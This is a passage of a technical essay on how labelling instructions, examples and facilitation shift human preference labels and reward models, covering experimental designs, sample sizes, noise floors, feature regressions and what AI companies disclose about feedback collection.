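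The ratio accounts for people who score everything near the top of the scale, because their randomly picked scores also vary little. But it can make someone look consistent on a particular theme just because they score that theme near the top. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores with an average of m can't have a variance above m × (100 − m), which is 2,500 for an average of 50 but only 475 for an average of 95. If a person's randomly picked scores have a variance of 1,000, their inconsistency on a theme they score at 95 on average can't exceed 0.48, however carelessly they answer.

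This limit may explain part of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm score. It also applies near zero, so it could produce a negative correlation only if people score more themes near the top of the scale than near zero.

The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. According to the paper's appendix, drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two comparisons.

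Some verdicts would change even if the researchers kept a random half of the raters. If the share of people who consider a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the prompts, about six of the 150 verdicts would change. The true number is probably higher, because Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts. A comparison with random halves would show how many of the 17 changes are related to inconsistency.

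The result shows that the choice of raters matters for borderline prompts, but it doesn't show that the people removed lacked real opinions. A better test would be to ask everyone to rate the same prompts again a week later and remove those whose scores changed most. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

They also reply to several objections. One is that a more detailed statistical model could handle the inconsistency as noise. They answer that labs should treat the four types differently, for example by removing answers with no preference behind them but improving questions whose wording affects the answer. Another objection is that errors average out over many labels, but they reply that systematic errors don't. A third is that repeated measurements cost too much, and they answer that even a small set of repeated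 items would help.

The researchers are less convincing when they argue that people weren't simply inattentive. They point out that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that it varied with content and wording. This counts against blaming a few careless people, but someone can pass three checks and still lose focus at some point during 150 prompts. The researchers accept that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data that labs use, and they think many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better.

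### The same instruction in three tasks

Suppose a lab tells labellers to prefer the response that agrees with the official source. The effect depends on what they are judging.

| Task | Example | What the instruction does |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a written policy | A customer wants a refund after 40 days, but the shop's policy allows 30 | Defines the right label |
| Checking facts | A tenant asks when a landlord must return a deposit | Helps labellers find the right label |
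| Judging contested values | A user asks whether assisted dying should be legal | Replaces the labellers' views with the government's |

In the refund case, the policy determines which response is right. A labeller may reasonably think 30 days is too short, but would still be wrong to prefer a response that promises a refund. Guidance can distort these labels only by misrepresenting the policy.

In the deposit case, the right answer doesn't depend on the lab's instructions. Checking the law helps labellers find that answer, unless the source is out of date. A large shift in the labels is an improvement here if it brings them closer to the facts.

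No source can establish which view of assisted dying a labeller should prefer. A lab may still decide, as a matter of policy, that its assistant should follow the official position or stay neutral. The labels can be good records of that policy, but they become misleading if the lab describes them as evidence of what people prefer.

Agreement between labellers gives some support for separating factual tasks from matters of taste. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, experts comparing AI-written reports agreed more about law (a kappa of 0.50) and science (0.48) than about daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). The differences are modest, probably because even a legal report involves matters of taste, such as how it is organised. A single response can raise several kinds of question, so a lab may need to assess the effect of its guidance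 separately for each quality it asks about.

### Four tests for a label shift

When guidance changes a lab's labels, as the script did in the screw example, four tests can help the lab decide whether to call the change a bias.

To check whether the change lasts, the lab can ask the same people again a week later, without the script. Simon et al. (2008) found that shifts in people's preferences while they made a decision disappeared within a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. If the labellers go back to the short answer, the script probably had only a passing effect. If they still prefer the list, the change has lasted, but it may be a habit of the kind Treiman and colleagues described rather than an improvement.

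**Stability under equivalent wording.** A second version of the script could praise answers that "cover everything the user might need" instead of "thorough" ones. If only one version changes the labels, labellers are probably reacting to the words more than the idea. Writing equivalent versions takes care. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that asking whether a response is "accurate and complete", rather than just accurate, adds a second criterion.

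**Agreement with careful judgement.** The lab can compare the labels with those of people who have more time and information but haven't heard the script. Those people could try both answers on a damaged screw. If the right label depends on a policy, the people who wrote it can say which label is right, and if it depends on a fact, labellers can check reliable sources. For matters of taste, perhaps the best available check is to show labellers a good argument for each response and ask again. Careful judgement can also be biased, because people who must give reasons may favour qualities that are easy to defend.

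**Shared understanding of the criterion.** Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. All three could label carefully and consistently while judging different qualities, so the other tests might not reveal the problem. A lab can check for this by asking labellers to explain the criterion, or by giving them a pair of answers that separates its possible meanings. For "thorough", it could pair a short answer that covers every common method with a long one that explains a single method in detail.

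If the lab wrote down its standard in advance, it is reasonable to call a shift a bias when it moves labels away from what people choose once they understand that standard and have time to apply it. Without a standard written in advance, the lab could redefine success to fit whatever labels it got. If the lab wants to learn people's own tastes, the labellers have to judge the shift. It is a distortion if they reject it on reflection, and more likely to be an improvement if they stand by it under different wordings. When the tests conflict, the lab should treat the question as unresolved.

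### Why agreement doesn't prove that labels are valid

Higher agreement among labellers does not alone show that guidance improved their labels, though labs often judge guidance this way. Labellers who always chose the longer response would agree perfectly, and would give the same answers next week, without judging quality at all. Agreement can also rise when a script leads most people to the wrong answer.

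High agreement may mean only that most cases are easy. *PairPref* (2026), which tests how assistants use a person's known preferences, reports that two annotators agreed on all 400 judgements about whether a preference was still valid. It also warns that agreement on the most common answer doesn't show that people agree on the exceptions. Suppose 95% of responses are safe, and two labellers each flag 5% of responses at random. They will agree about 90% of the time, even though neither can recognise an unsafe response.

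A lab can also raise agreement by removing people who disagree. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of AI answers. The researchers excluded one person, whose agreement with the others was 0.49. Agreement among the other five was 0.56. Low agreement alone can't show whether the excluded person was careless. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice, so they may have differed largely on when to call two answers equal.

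For contested values, low agreement can be the correct result. If people are evenly divided over whether an assistant should tell a rude joke, a reward difference of 0 between telling it and declining accurately represents their views. Guidance that persuades 90% of labellers to choose the polite response raises both their agreement and the reward for politeness, even though the public is still evenly divided.

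## How can a lab test whether its protocol changes the reward model?

To test whether its protocol changes the reward model, a lab could randomly assign labellers to different versions of the protocol, have every group judge the same pairs of responses, train a reward model on each group's labels in the same way, and compare the models. A lab that collects all its labels under one protocol has nothing to compare them with, so it can't tell how its guidance affected them. Lambert lists as open questions how a user interface affects preference data and whether professional labellers follow their instructions or their own values. The experiment could answer both for the lab's own protocol.

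Suppose a lab's instructions praise thorough answers, and its assistant has started answering almost everything with a list. The lab collects how-to questions like the one about the damaged screw, each with one response written as a list and one as prose. The results in this example are invented, but the sample sizes and margins of error come from standard formulas.

### Choosing the arms

| Arm | What labellers get | Labels favouring the list |
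|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Only the question "Which response is better?" | 50% |
| Instructions | The question and the lab's written instructions | 53% |
| Examples | Instructions and worked examples | 57% |
| Contact | Instructions, examples and calls with someone who gives no advice on judging | 57% |
| Facilitation | Instructions, examples and calls with a facilitator who advises on judging | 58% |

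The instructions moved the labels by 3 points, and the worked examples moved them by another 4. The facilitators' advice added only 1 point compared with the contact arm. This is the fair comparison because people who expect a weekly call may work more carefully whatever the caller talks about. Calls in the contact arm should therefore be as long and frequent as the facilitators' calls, but cover only matters such as pay and software.

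This design measures what examples add to the instructions. A lab would need a sixth arm to measure the effect of examples alone.

The lab must randomly assign people before anyone sees any guidance, and it should record who drops out of each arm. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed someone from their training experiment, the replacement judged the same pairs. This kept the material the same, but dropout can still leave different kinds of people in each arm. For example, if long calls drive impatient people out of the facilitation arm, the patient ones who remain may like long answers more. The lab should therefore also analyze everyone it assigned, including people who later failed a quality check.

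### Giving every arm the same pairs

Labels can differ between two datasets because the responses differ. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared two public datasets whose annotators had received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from many language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model had to write four responses with diverse values, so the responses differed mostly in content. A lab that gave each arm different responses could easily mistake the resulting difference in labels for an effect of guidance.

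*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how tightly a study can control the material. It placed the same advertisement at four points in the same AI answer and had people compare every pair of positions. People judged all 1,548 comparisons once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without the mark. With the mark, their preferred position moved towards the end of the answer. The mark was the only change on the screen, so it is the likely cause, provided the annotators in the two conditions were alike.

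In the worked example, each arm has 300 people who judge 50 pairs apiece, for a total of 15,000 labels. Of these people, 240 label 12,000 training pairs, with one label per pair, and the other 60 label 600 test pairs, with five labels per pair. Keeping the groups separate prevents a reward model from scoring well just because it has learned the habits of the people whose labels are used to test it. The lab also needs some pairs in which the prose is longer than the list. Otherwise it can't tell whether people prefer lists or longer responses.

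### How many labels the lab needs

The lab wants to detect a rise from 50% to 53% in the share of labels favouring the list. The usual formula, which *Stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials* derives for two equal arms, gives the number of independent labels per arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.53, n is about 4,350.

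Labels from one person aren't independent, because someone who likes lists tends to choose them throughout. If any two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the lab needs more labels:

| Labels per person | Labels per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,300 | 630 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 300 |
| 200 | 47,700 | 238 |

Collecting 200 labels per person instead of 50 triples the cost and reduces the number of people needed by only about 60. The lab should estimate the correlation in a pilot, because the required sample size depends heavily on it. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, with 50 labels per person, each arm would need 940 people.

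A correlation of 0.05 may be too low for lists. Movva and colleagues found that annotators in Community Alignment disagreed more about lists than about any other feature. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The reported spread in preferences implies a within-person correlation of roughly 0.04 for pairs that differ by one standard deviation on this feature, and a higher one for pairs that differ more.

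The example also involves four comparisons between arms, which makes at least one false alarm more likely than with a single comparison. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, calculates sample sizes and can apply Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Keeping 80% power under the correction's strictest threshold would require about 430 people per arm instead of 300.

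In the facilitation and contact arms, labels also cluster by caller, which makes differences harder to detect. Suppose 20 callers look after 15 people each, and labels from different people with the same caller have a correlation of 0.01. The 15,000 labels then give about as much information as 1,400 independent ones, and a lab comparing two such arms could reliably detect a difference of five points but not three. With 60 callers looking after five people each, it could detect a difference of just under four points.

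The five arms, with 300 people each, need 75,000 labels in total. At $1 per label, the low end of Lambert's range for human labels, the labels would cost $75,000, not including the callers' wages.

### Training the reward models in the same way

Every arm's reward model should use the same base model, settings and rule for when to stop training. If the lab tunes the settings separately for each arm, it can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the tuning.

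Ties need the same care. If the instructions make people more willing to record a tie, and the lab discards ties, the arms end up with different pairs in their training data. Ai and colleagues keep ties by using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. In terms of rewards, the chances of the three possible labels are in the proportions

A wins : B wins : tie = e^(r(A) + δ) : e^(r(B)) : ν × e^((r(A) + r(B) + δ)/2)

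Here δ is the advantage of appearing as response A, and ν is how readily people record a tie. If the two responses have equal rewards, δ = 0, and ν = 1, then each label has a one-in-three chance. By fitting δ and ν separately for each arm, a lab can tell whether guidance changed what people preferred or only how they used the buttons.

### Measuring the noise floor

Two reward models would differ even if the protocol had no effect, so the lab has to know how much they would differ by chance alone (the noise floor).

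Some of the disagreement between reward models comes from randomness in training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and varied only the random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. On the two tasks that used human preference labels, the standard deviation of the models' accuracy on new pairs from the same source was less than one percentage point. But two models built on base models from different seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. A lab that trained one reward model per experimental arm could easily mistake this much disagreement for an effect of its instructions.

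*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models identically and found that the gap between a model's scores for two responses varied substantially from model to model. Subtracting a constant from the scores doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves that gap unchanged. The arms in the worked example share a base model, which removes one source of variation, but the lab should still train about ten models per arm, as Kern and colleagues did with their tweet classifiers.

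Reinforcement learning adds more noise. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times on each of two reward objectives. A measure of how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning was 0.05, −0.07 and 0.11 for one objective, and 0.08, 0.11 and 0.06 for the other. A single run of each could have made either objective look better. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats a change of seed as the control condition for every other comparison, and reports that variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error people usually quote.

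Repeated training on the same labels doesn't show how the result would change with different labellers. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) varied the starting weights of the final layer and also varied the data, by randomly counting each comparison twice or leaving it out. For a protocol experiment, the lab should randomly select labellers and include all of their comparisons, instead of selecting comparisons one by one, because each person's labels share that person's tastes.

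The simplest way to estimate how much two reward models differ by chance is to split the people in the minimal arm into random halves and train a model on each half. In the example, each half has 120 people and 6,000 training labels. Sampling of labellers alone would typically make the two models differ by about 0.07 in the average reward gap between lists and prose. The typical chance difference between full arms is smaller, about 0.05, because they have twice the labels. Using the difference between halves as the threshold for full arms would therefore make the test too strict.

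More complicated results, such as how often two models choose the same response, can't easily be converted from half arms to full arms. For these, the lab can check whether models trained on half of the minimal arm and half of the instructions arm differ more than models trained on the two halves of the minimal arm. It can also pool the people from both arms, randomly split them into two new groups and retrain. If it does this 99 times and the real arms differ more than any of the shuffled pairs, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 100.

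### Comparing the reward models

In the example, the 3-point shift caused by the instructions raises the reward gap by 0.12. This is about two and a half times the typical chance difference, so the lab should be able to detect it by measuring the average reward gap between lists and prose on the test pairs.

The lab can learn more by plotting one model's gaps against the other's. If the instructions add the same amount to every list, the points move up together. If the instructions only make people more consistent, large gaps grow while small gaps stay small, and the order of the responses doesn't change.

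A grid that tests every model on every arm's labels gives a different view. If all the models do well on one arm's labels, those labels are easier to predict, perhaps because its labellers were more consistent. If each model does best on its own arm's labels, the arms taught different preferences. For two arms, the size of this advantage is

average accuracy on own arm's labels − average accuracy on the other arm's labels

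Kern and colleagues' tweet classifiers showed no such advantage. On one of their two measures, performance depended more on which arm supplied the test labels than on which arm supplied the training labels.

But a grid can easily miss a small shift. Suppose the reward gaps in the minimal arm follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A shift of 0.12 reverses the order of about 5% of pairs, but people were almost evenly split on those pairs, so the expected advantage is only about 0.14 percentage points. A shift of 1.2, like the one in the original screw example, would give an advantage of about 11 points. A flat grid therefore rules out large changes in what people prefer, but it is only weak evidence against the small, consistent shifts that optimisation can enlarge.

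Best-of-n selection shows how a difference in rewards affects which answers are selected. For each new prompt, the lab samples 64 responses from one language model. Each arm's reward model scores the same 64, and the lab keeps the response with the highest score. With a reward gap of 0.12, about 57% of the selected responses are lists. Detecting this effect takes about 800 prompts, or fewer if the analysis accounts for both models' selections coming from the same responses. The prompts need no human labels, so the lab can use several thousand.

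### Finding which features moved

Lists tend to be longer than prose, so the lab still doesn't know what its instructions taught. It can fit a regression to the labels from the minimal and instructions arms:

log-odds of choosing A = δ + Σ (βₖ + γₖ × G) × Δₖ

Δₖ is the difference between A and B on feature k, such as length, hedging or list formatting. G is 1 in the instructions arm and 0 in the minimal arm. βₖ is the weight people give the feature without instructions, and γₖ is how much the instructions change that weight.

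With list formatting as the only feature, γ is 0.12. Suppose the lab adds length, and γ for lists falls to 0.02 and γ for length is 0.15 per standard deviation. The lists in this dataset are on average two-thirds of a standard deviation longer than the prose, so length accounts for 0.10 of the 0.12. The instructions apparently taught people to prefer longer answers, which led them to favor lists because lists tend to be longer.

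Random assignment makes γ, the difference between the two arms' weights, more trustworthy than β. A positive β for length may mean only that better models wrote longer answers. But both arms judged the same responses, so γ must come from the protocol or from chance. The regression can still attribute the difference to the wrong feature if two features nearly always occur together.

The lab should let the weights vary from person to person, since one arm may by chance contain more people who like lists. It shouldn't draw strong conclusions from any one person's estimated weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which analysed people's choices in PRISM, found stable differences between people in how they weighed features, but individual estimates from short histories reproduced poorly.

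### How this works in a study of citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues used this kind of regression in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) to study how citations affect preferences between AI answers to scientific questions. They found only two suitable public datasets. SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons, labelled by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA supplied 169.

A simple regression could mislead, because if one language model writes excellent answers and also cites many different papers, its wins make varied citations look attractive. Hou and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which estimates overall effects alongside adjustments for groups in the data. For SciArena, the groups included the language models that wrote the answers, the types of question and the academic subjects. Some effects could also vary between groups, so length could matter more in one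 subject than in another. The adjustments for the 23 language models ranked them in nearly the same order as SciArena's own leaderboard (a correlation of 0.92), which suggests that the adjustments captured quality.

The table shows by how many percentage points a response's chance of winning changed when its lead on a feature rose by one standard deviation.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
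| Variety of sources cited | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Content missing from the other response | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |

In both datasets, people preferred more varied sources but fewer citations in total. The results for length are harder to reconcile. Hou and colleagues suggest that the annotators, the collection setup and the responses may all have contributed to the difference, but their data can't separate these effects. A randomised protocol experiment would remove this uncertainty.

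They also propose that labs use mixed-effects models to check the effects of protocol choices. This seems right if the models also include an interaction for the arm and a term for the individual labeller, which theirs lack. They warn that their results are correlations. In a randomised experiment, that warning still applies to β, but much less to γ.

### Searching for features nobody suspected

The regression covers only features that somebody thought to measure. Movva and colleagues built a tool that identifies candidate features automatically. It converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks the difference into 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".

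The tool finds these features without using the labels, so a lab could run it once on the shared pairs before collecting any feedback and fix the same list of features for every arm. The lab would also find out early if its responses hardly vary on the feature it cares about.

On average across seven datasets, a regression on these features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The tool misses the rest, which probably includes accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because the numbers are unlikely to capture correctness. If guidance mainly led people to check facts, the tool could miss the guidance's most important effect. The lab also needs to correct for the number of tests, because with 32 features and four comparisons between arms, about six results would look significant at the 5% level even if nothing had changed.

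A lab could also use the method from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which has a language model write principles that explain a set of preference labels. Movva and colleagues report, however, that their own method found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds readable features into the reward model, so a lab could compare what the models from two arms reward without fitting a separate regression.

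### Testing pairs edited in one feature

A lab can separate length from formatting more directly by changing only one of them in a response. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite a response to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both carried any traces of the rewriting model's style. They made 100 pairs for each feature.

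In the worked example, the lab makes one set of pairs that differ only in formatting and another that differ only in length. If the instructions raise the reward for longer versions but not for lists, that confirms the regression. The lab should compare average reward gaps, because counting which version scores higher gives a gap of 0.01 the same weight as a gap of 3. Flaws in the editing, such as making the longer versions slightly vaguer, matter less than usual here because every arm's model scores the same pairs.

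Edits can also reveal an effect that a regression misses. In SciArena, the age of the cited papers had no significant effect on the choices of four AI judges. But when Hou and colleagues replaced the publication years in one ResearchQA response's reference list with wrong ones, all four judges became less likely to choose that response. Wrong past years reduced that likelihood more than impossible future years did, which suggests the judges weren't simply checking whether a date made sense.

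The lab should also show some of the edited pairs to its labellers. If labellers in the instructions arm prefer the longer versions but the reward model trained on their feedback doesn't score those versions higher, the model didn't learn the shift in their preferences.

### What would count as no meaningful effect

A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was too small. To conclude that guidance has no meaningful effect, the lab has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Kaplan that sets such limits in advance. It also includes a test on two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference to detect, and positive controls with a known effect.

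If the lab sets the limit at three points either way, the whole 90% interval around the measured difference must lie between −3 and 3. With 15,000 labels in each arm, the interval extends 1.8 points on either side of the difference, and the lab has about a 75% chance of passing the test if guidance has no effect. The facilitators' advice moved the labels by 1 point, which would pass with an interval of −0.8 to 2.8. But allowing for differences between 60 callers widens the interval to −1.2 to 3.2, which exceeds the limit, so the result is inconclusive.

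The lab can easily make a positive control by copying the minimal arm's labels, changing 3% of them from favoring prose to favoring lists, and training a reward model on the result. If the lab's comparisons can't detect this planted shift, then finding no effect from the instructions is only weak evidence that there is none.

A tolerance of three points may also be far too large, because optimisation can magnify the shift. If the lab trains with a penalty weight of 0.1 and wants the assistant's share of lists to change by no more than five points, the labels can't shift by more than half a point. Detecting a shift that small would take about 157,000 independent labels per arm.

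Optimisation also magnifies chance differences between the arms. On the same assumptions, two arms with identical protocols and 15,000 labels each would typically produce assistants whose shares of lists differ by about 11 percentage points, only because different people did the labelling. An experiment of this size can therefore show that guidance has little effect under light optimisation, but not under heavy optimisation. The lab should state the penalty weight or the value of n for which its conclusion holds.

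### Judging the outputs when evaluation has a protocol too

None of these comparisons shows which arm's reward model is better. The lab could ask people to judge the responses that each model selects, but they would need a protocol too. Evaluators who read the instructions that praise thoroughness will tend to favour the model trained on labels collected under those instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a lab must ask whether its labels measure preferences before it asks how to combine them, and this applies to evaluation labels too.

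A lab can randomly assign new evaluators to the minimal protocol or the instructions and have both groups judge the same outputs. If both groups prefer the same reward model's choices, the conclusion doesn't depend on the evaluation protocol. If each group prefers the model trained under its own protocol, the lab has to decide which standard it wants, and collecting more evaluations won't settle that. For tasks with checkable answers, the lab can count errors instead.

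A lab can have the same people use both protocols. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), for example, experts alternated between scoring work against a rubric and choosing between two pieces of work. This keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison. The design is better for comparing answer formats than for testing guidance, because people can't forget the instructions before going back to the minimal protocol.

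AI judges have biases of their own. Ai and colleagues tested eight of them, and even the most stable changed about a quarter of their decisions when the two responses swapped places. In SciArena, three of the four AI judges that Hou and colleagues tested clearly favoured longer answers, while people showed no reliable preference. A lab that used one of those three to measure length bias would be relying on a judge with the same bias.

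### A cheaper version for small teams

A small team can keep only two arms, the minimal protocol and its current one, and look only for large effects. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 independent labels per arm. If each person gives 20 labels, and labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, each arm needs 750 labels from 38 people, for a total of 1,500 labels. The labels are most useful if the team collects them on pairs edited to differ in the one or two features it is worried about.

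750 labels are too few to train reward models on, because differences between the arms' models would be almost all noise. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) used about 9,200 human-labelled comparisons, and its reward models still predicted only 58.6% of new labels correctly on average.

The team can instead simulate this step by taking a large public preference dataset, changing enough labels to reproduce the measured shift, and training reward models on the original and altered versions. This shows whether a shift of that size would appear in the trained reward model, assuming guidance would have affected the public dataset's labellers in the same way.

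Labs can use free software, *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), for some of the work. It lets researchers switch parts of a feedback interface on and off, records what participants do and passes their answers to a reward model. Metz and colleagues designed it for recordings of agents acting in an environment, so a team that works with text would have to adapt the display.

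## What should a lab report about how it collected feedback?

A lab that tests its protocol learns how its guidance affects its own labels. Outsiders can use the result, or look for problems the lab missed, only if they know what labellers saw and when. Few labs publish this. OpenAI disclosed much more about the labellers for InstructGPT in 2022 than about those for its recent models. New laws require AI companies to describe their training data, but the public descriptions need to include very little about guidance.

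### What labs disclose now

Nvidia has published one of the fullest recent accounts of how a lab collected feedback. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues name the vendor that collected the comparisons (Scale AI), list the answer options and print the ranking guidelines. Labellers had to judge responses first on how well they followed the prompt's instructions, then on correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. If two responses tied on everything else, labellers had to prefer the shorter one.

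These details help a reader trace a bias to its source. If a reward model trained on this data favours headings and lists, Nvidia may have intended some of that preference, because it told labellers in its guidelines to prefer better formatting when the prompt didn't ask for a particular format. A reader can also check the worked examples. Response 1 wins in all three of the paper's examples that have a winner. This could have taught labellers to favour the first response, but it probably had little effect, since they chose the second slightly more often.

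The paper also shows why a lab should report what it excluded. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between labellers, was 0.49 on the raw labels. Removing outlying answers and the pairs with the widest disagreement raised it to 0.84, and dropping pairs with no overall winner raised it to 0.88. A reader who saw only the 0.88 would think the labellers had nearly always agreed.

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This is true, though Nvidia's release comes close to being a counterexample. It includes the labels, the guidelines, a reward model and an assistant trained with that reward model. But the paper includes only four of the guidelines' worked examples, and the assistant started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preference data that it hasn't released.

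The companies with the most widely used assistants disclose less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. One indicator covers the instructions a developer gives for each of its five largest sources of human-generated data. The company got no point on this indicator for OpenAI's o3 model, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists OpenAI's human data sources, instructions and labour practices as "Not disclosed".

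Anthropic got no point for Claude 4 either, because the scorers couldn't tell whether it still used the labelling instructions described in its earlier research, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The system cards for Claude 4 and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 mention preference selection as a task for crowd workers. Anthropic's *Model training notice* adds that reviewers judge responses on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, but that list doesn't show which criterion takes priority when two conflict.

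The average score on the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The researchers rewrote the indicators between the two editions, and stricter indicators may explain some of the fall. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. IBM scored on all 12 indicators about acquiring data, so high scores are possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

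### What existing templates ask about guidance

Researchers have proposed several voluntary templates for documenting datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, asks how a team collected and labelled its data and who did the work. Bender and Friedman's data statements, designed for language data, ask about the backgrounds of the annotators and of the people who wrote their guidelines. *CrowdWorkSheets*, by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), is the closest to what a preference dataset needs. It asks what precise instructions the team gave annotators, how it chose the wording, and how any communication with annotators affected the labels.

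None of these was designed for a project that rewrites its instructions every few weeks. A team could answer every question truthfully by attaching its final instructions, even if most of its labels came from people who had read an earlier version. If a vendor manages the labellers, the Transparency Index calls for the instructions that the developer gave the vendor, but the vendor may have shortened them, added examples or explained them in a call.

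The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The official form, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers all stages of training, including alignment. Providers report data labelled by people under "Other sources of data", where they tick a box and write a description in their own words. The form doesn't specifically require instructions, examples or quality checks.

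OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) shows how little a public training summary can reveal about feedback collection. In a two-sentence entry, OpenAI writes that it and its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks", and gives the example of hiring experienced professionals to create data about knowledge work. The entry doesn't mention preference labels. Providers are supposed to publish the summary by the time a model goes on sale in the EU, but this one is marked version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after GPT-5.2's release.

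The gap exists partly because the summary has a different purpose. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that it is meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A novelist who wants to know whether a company copied her books doesn't need its labelling instructions. The form could still have covered more. Open Future's *AIA transparency template blueprint* (2024) proposed that companies describe their annotation methods, how they checked the labels and, for crowdsourced work, how they recruited annotators and what task they set.

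A more specific form wouldn't guarantee specific answers. On its form, the Commission asks companies for the main websites they crawled, but the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that no provider had named them. The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

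The AI Act also requires technical documentation that the public doesn't see. Providers must give it to the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on their models, as Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* explains. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a standard form they can use. According to the Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?*, the final version of the code contains questions about how companies obtained and selected their data, including how they annotated it. Regulators may therefore learn more about labelling than the public does. Providers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt from this documentation, but they still have to publish the summary.

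California also has a disclosure law, which requires a "high-level summary" of training data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general.

### A minimum record

A lab's record can be short, but it should let a reader reconstruct what a labeller saw, separate labels collected under different guidance, and check whether a change in the labels follows a change in the protocol.

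| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Screenshots of every version of the screen | What could labellers see when they chose? |
| The exact question and answer options | Were they choosing the better response, the safer one or the one they would like to receive? |
| Every version of the instructions, with dates | Which standard applied to each label? |
| Worked examples and practice items | What else did the winning responses have in common? |
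| Training scripts, facilitators' scripts and chat-room answers | What did people tell labellers outside the written instructions? |
| Codes for labellers and facilitators | Does a pattern come from many people or a few? |
| Which response came first, and which model wrote each one | Could order or the quality of the models explain the preference? |
| How labellers recorded ties, and what the lab did with them | Did people without a preference have to pick a side? |
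| Exclusions, with reasons and the original labels | Did the quality check remove bad work or unpopular opinions? |
| Results of protocol tests, or "none" | Has anyone measured the effect of the guidance? |

The lab can keep the items that describe the whole project as ordinary documents, but it must attach the others to each label. For example, every label needs the version number of the instructions the labeller had read, because dated instructions are of little use if nobody knows which version each label was based on. Having the software store this number is safer than working it out from dates, since a labeller who was away on the day of a change may have continued with the old instructions.

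An answer given in a chat room is a new instruction if it changes how people label, so the lab should give it a date and a version number like any other instruction.

### A sample record

Suppose a lab collects preference labels for an assistant that answers cooking questions, and changes the labelers' instructions halfway through. The project and its figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
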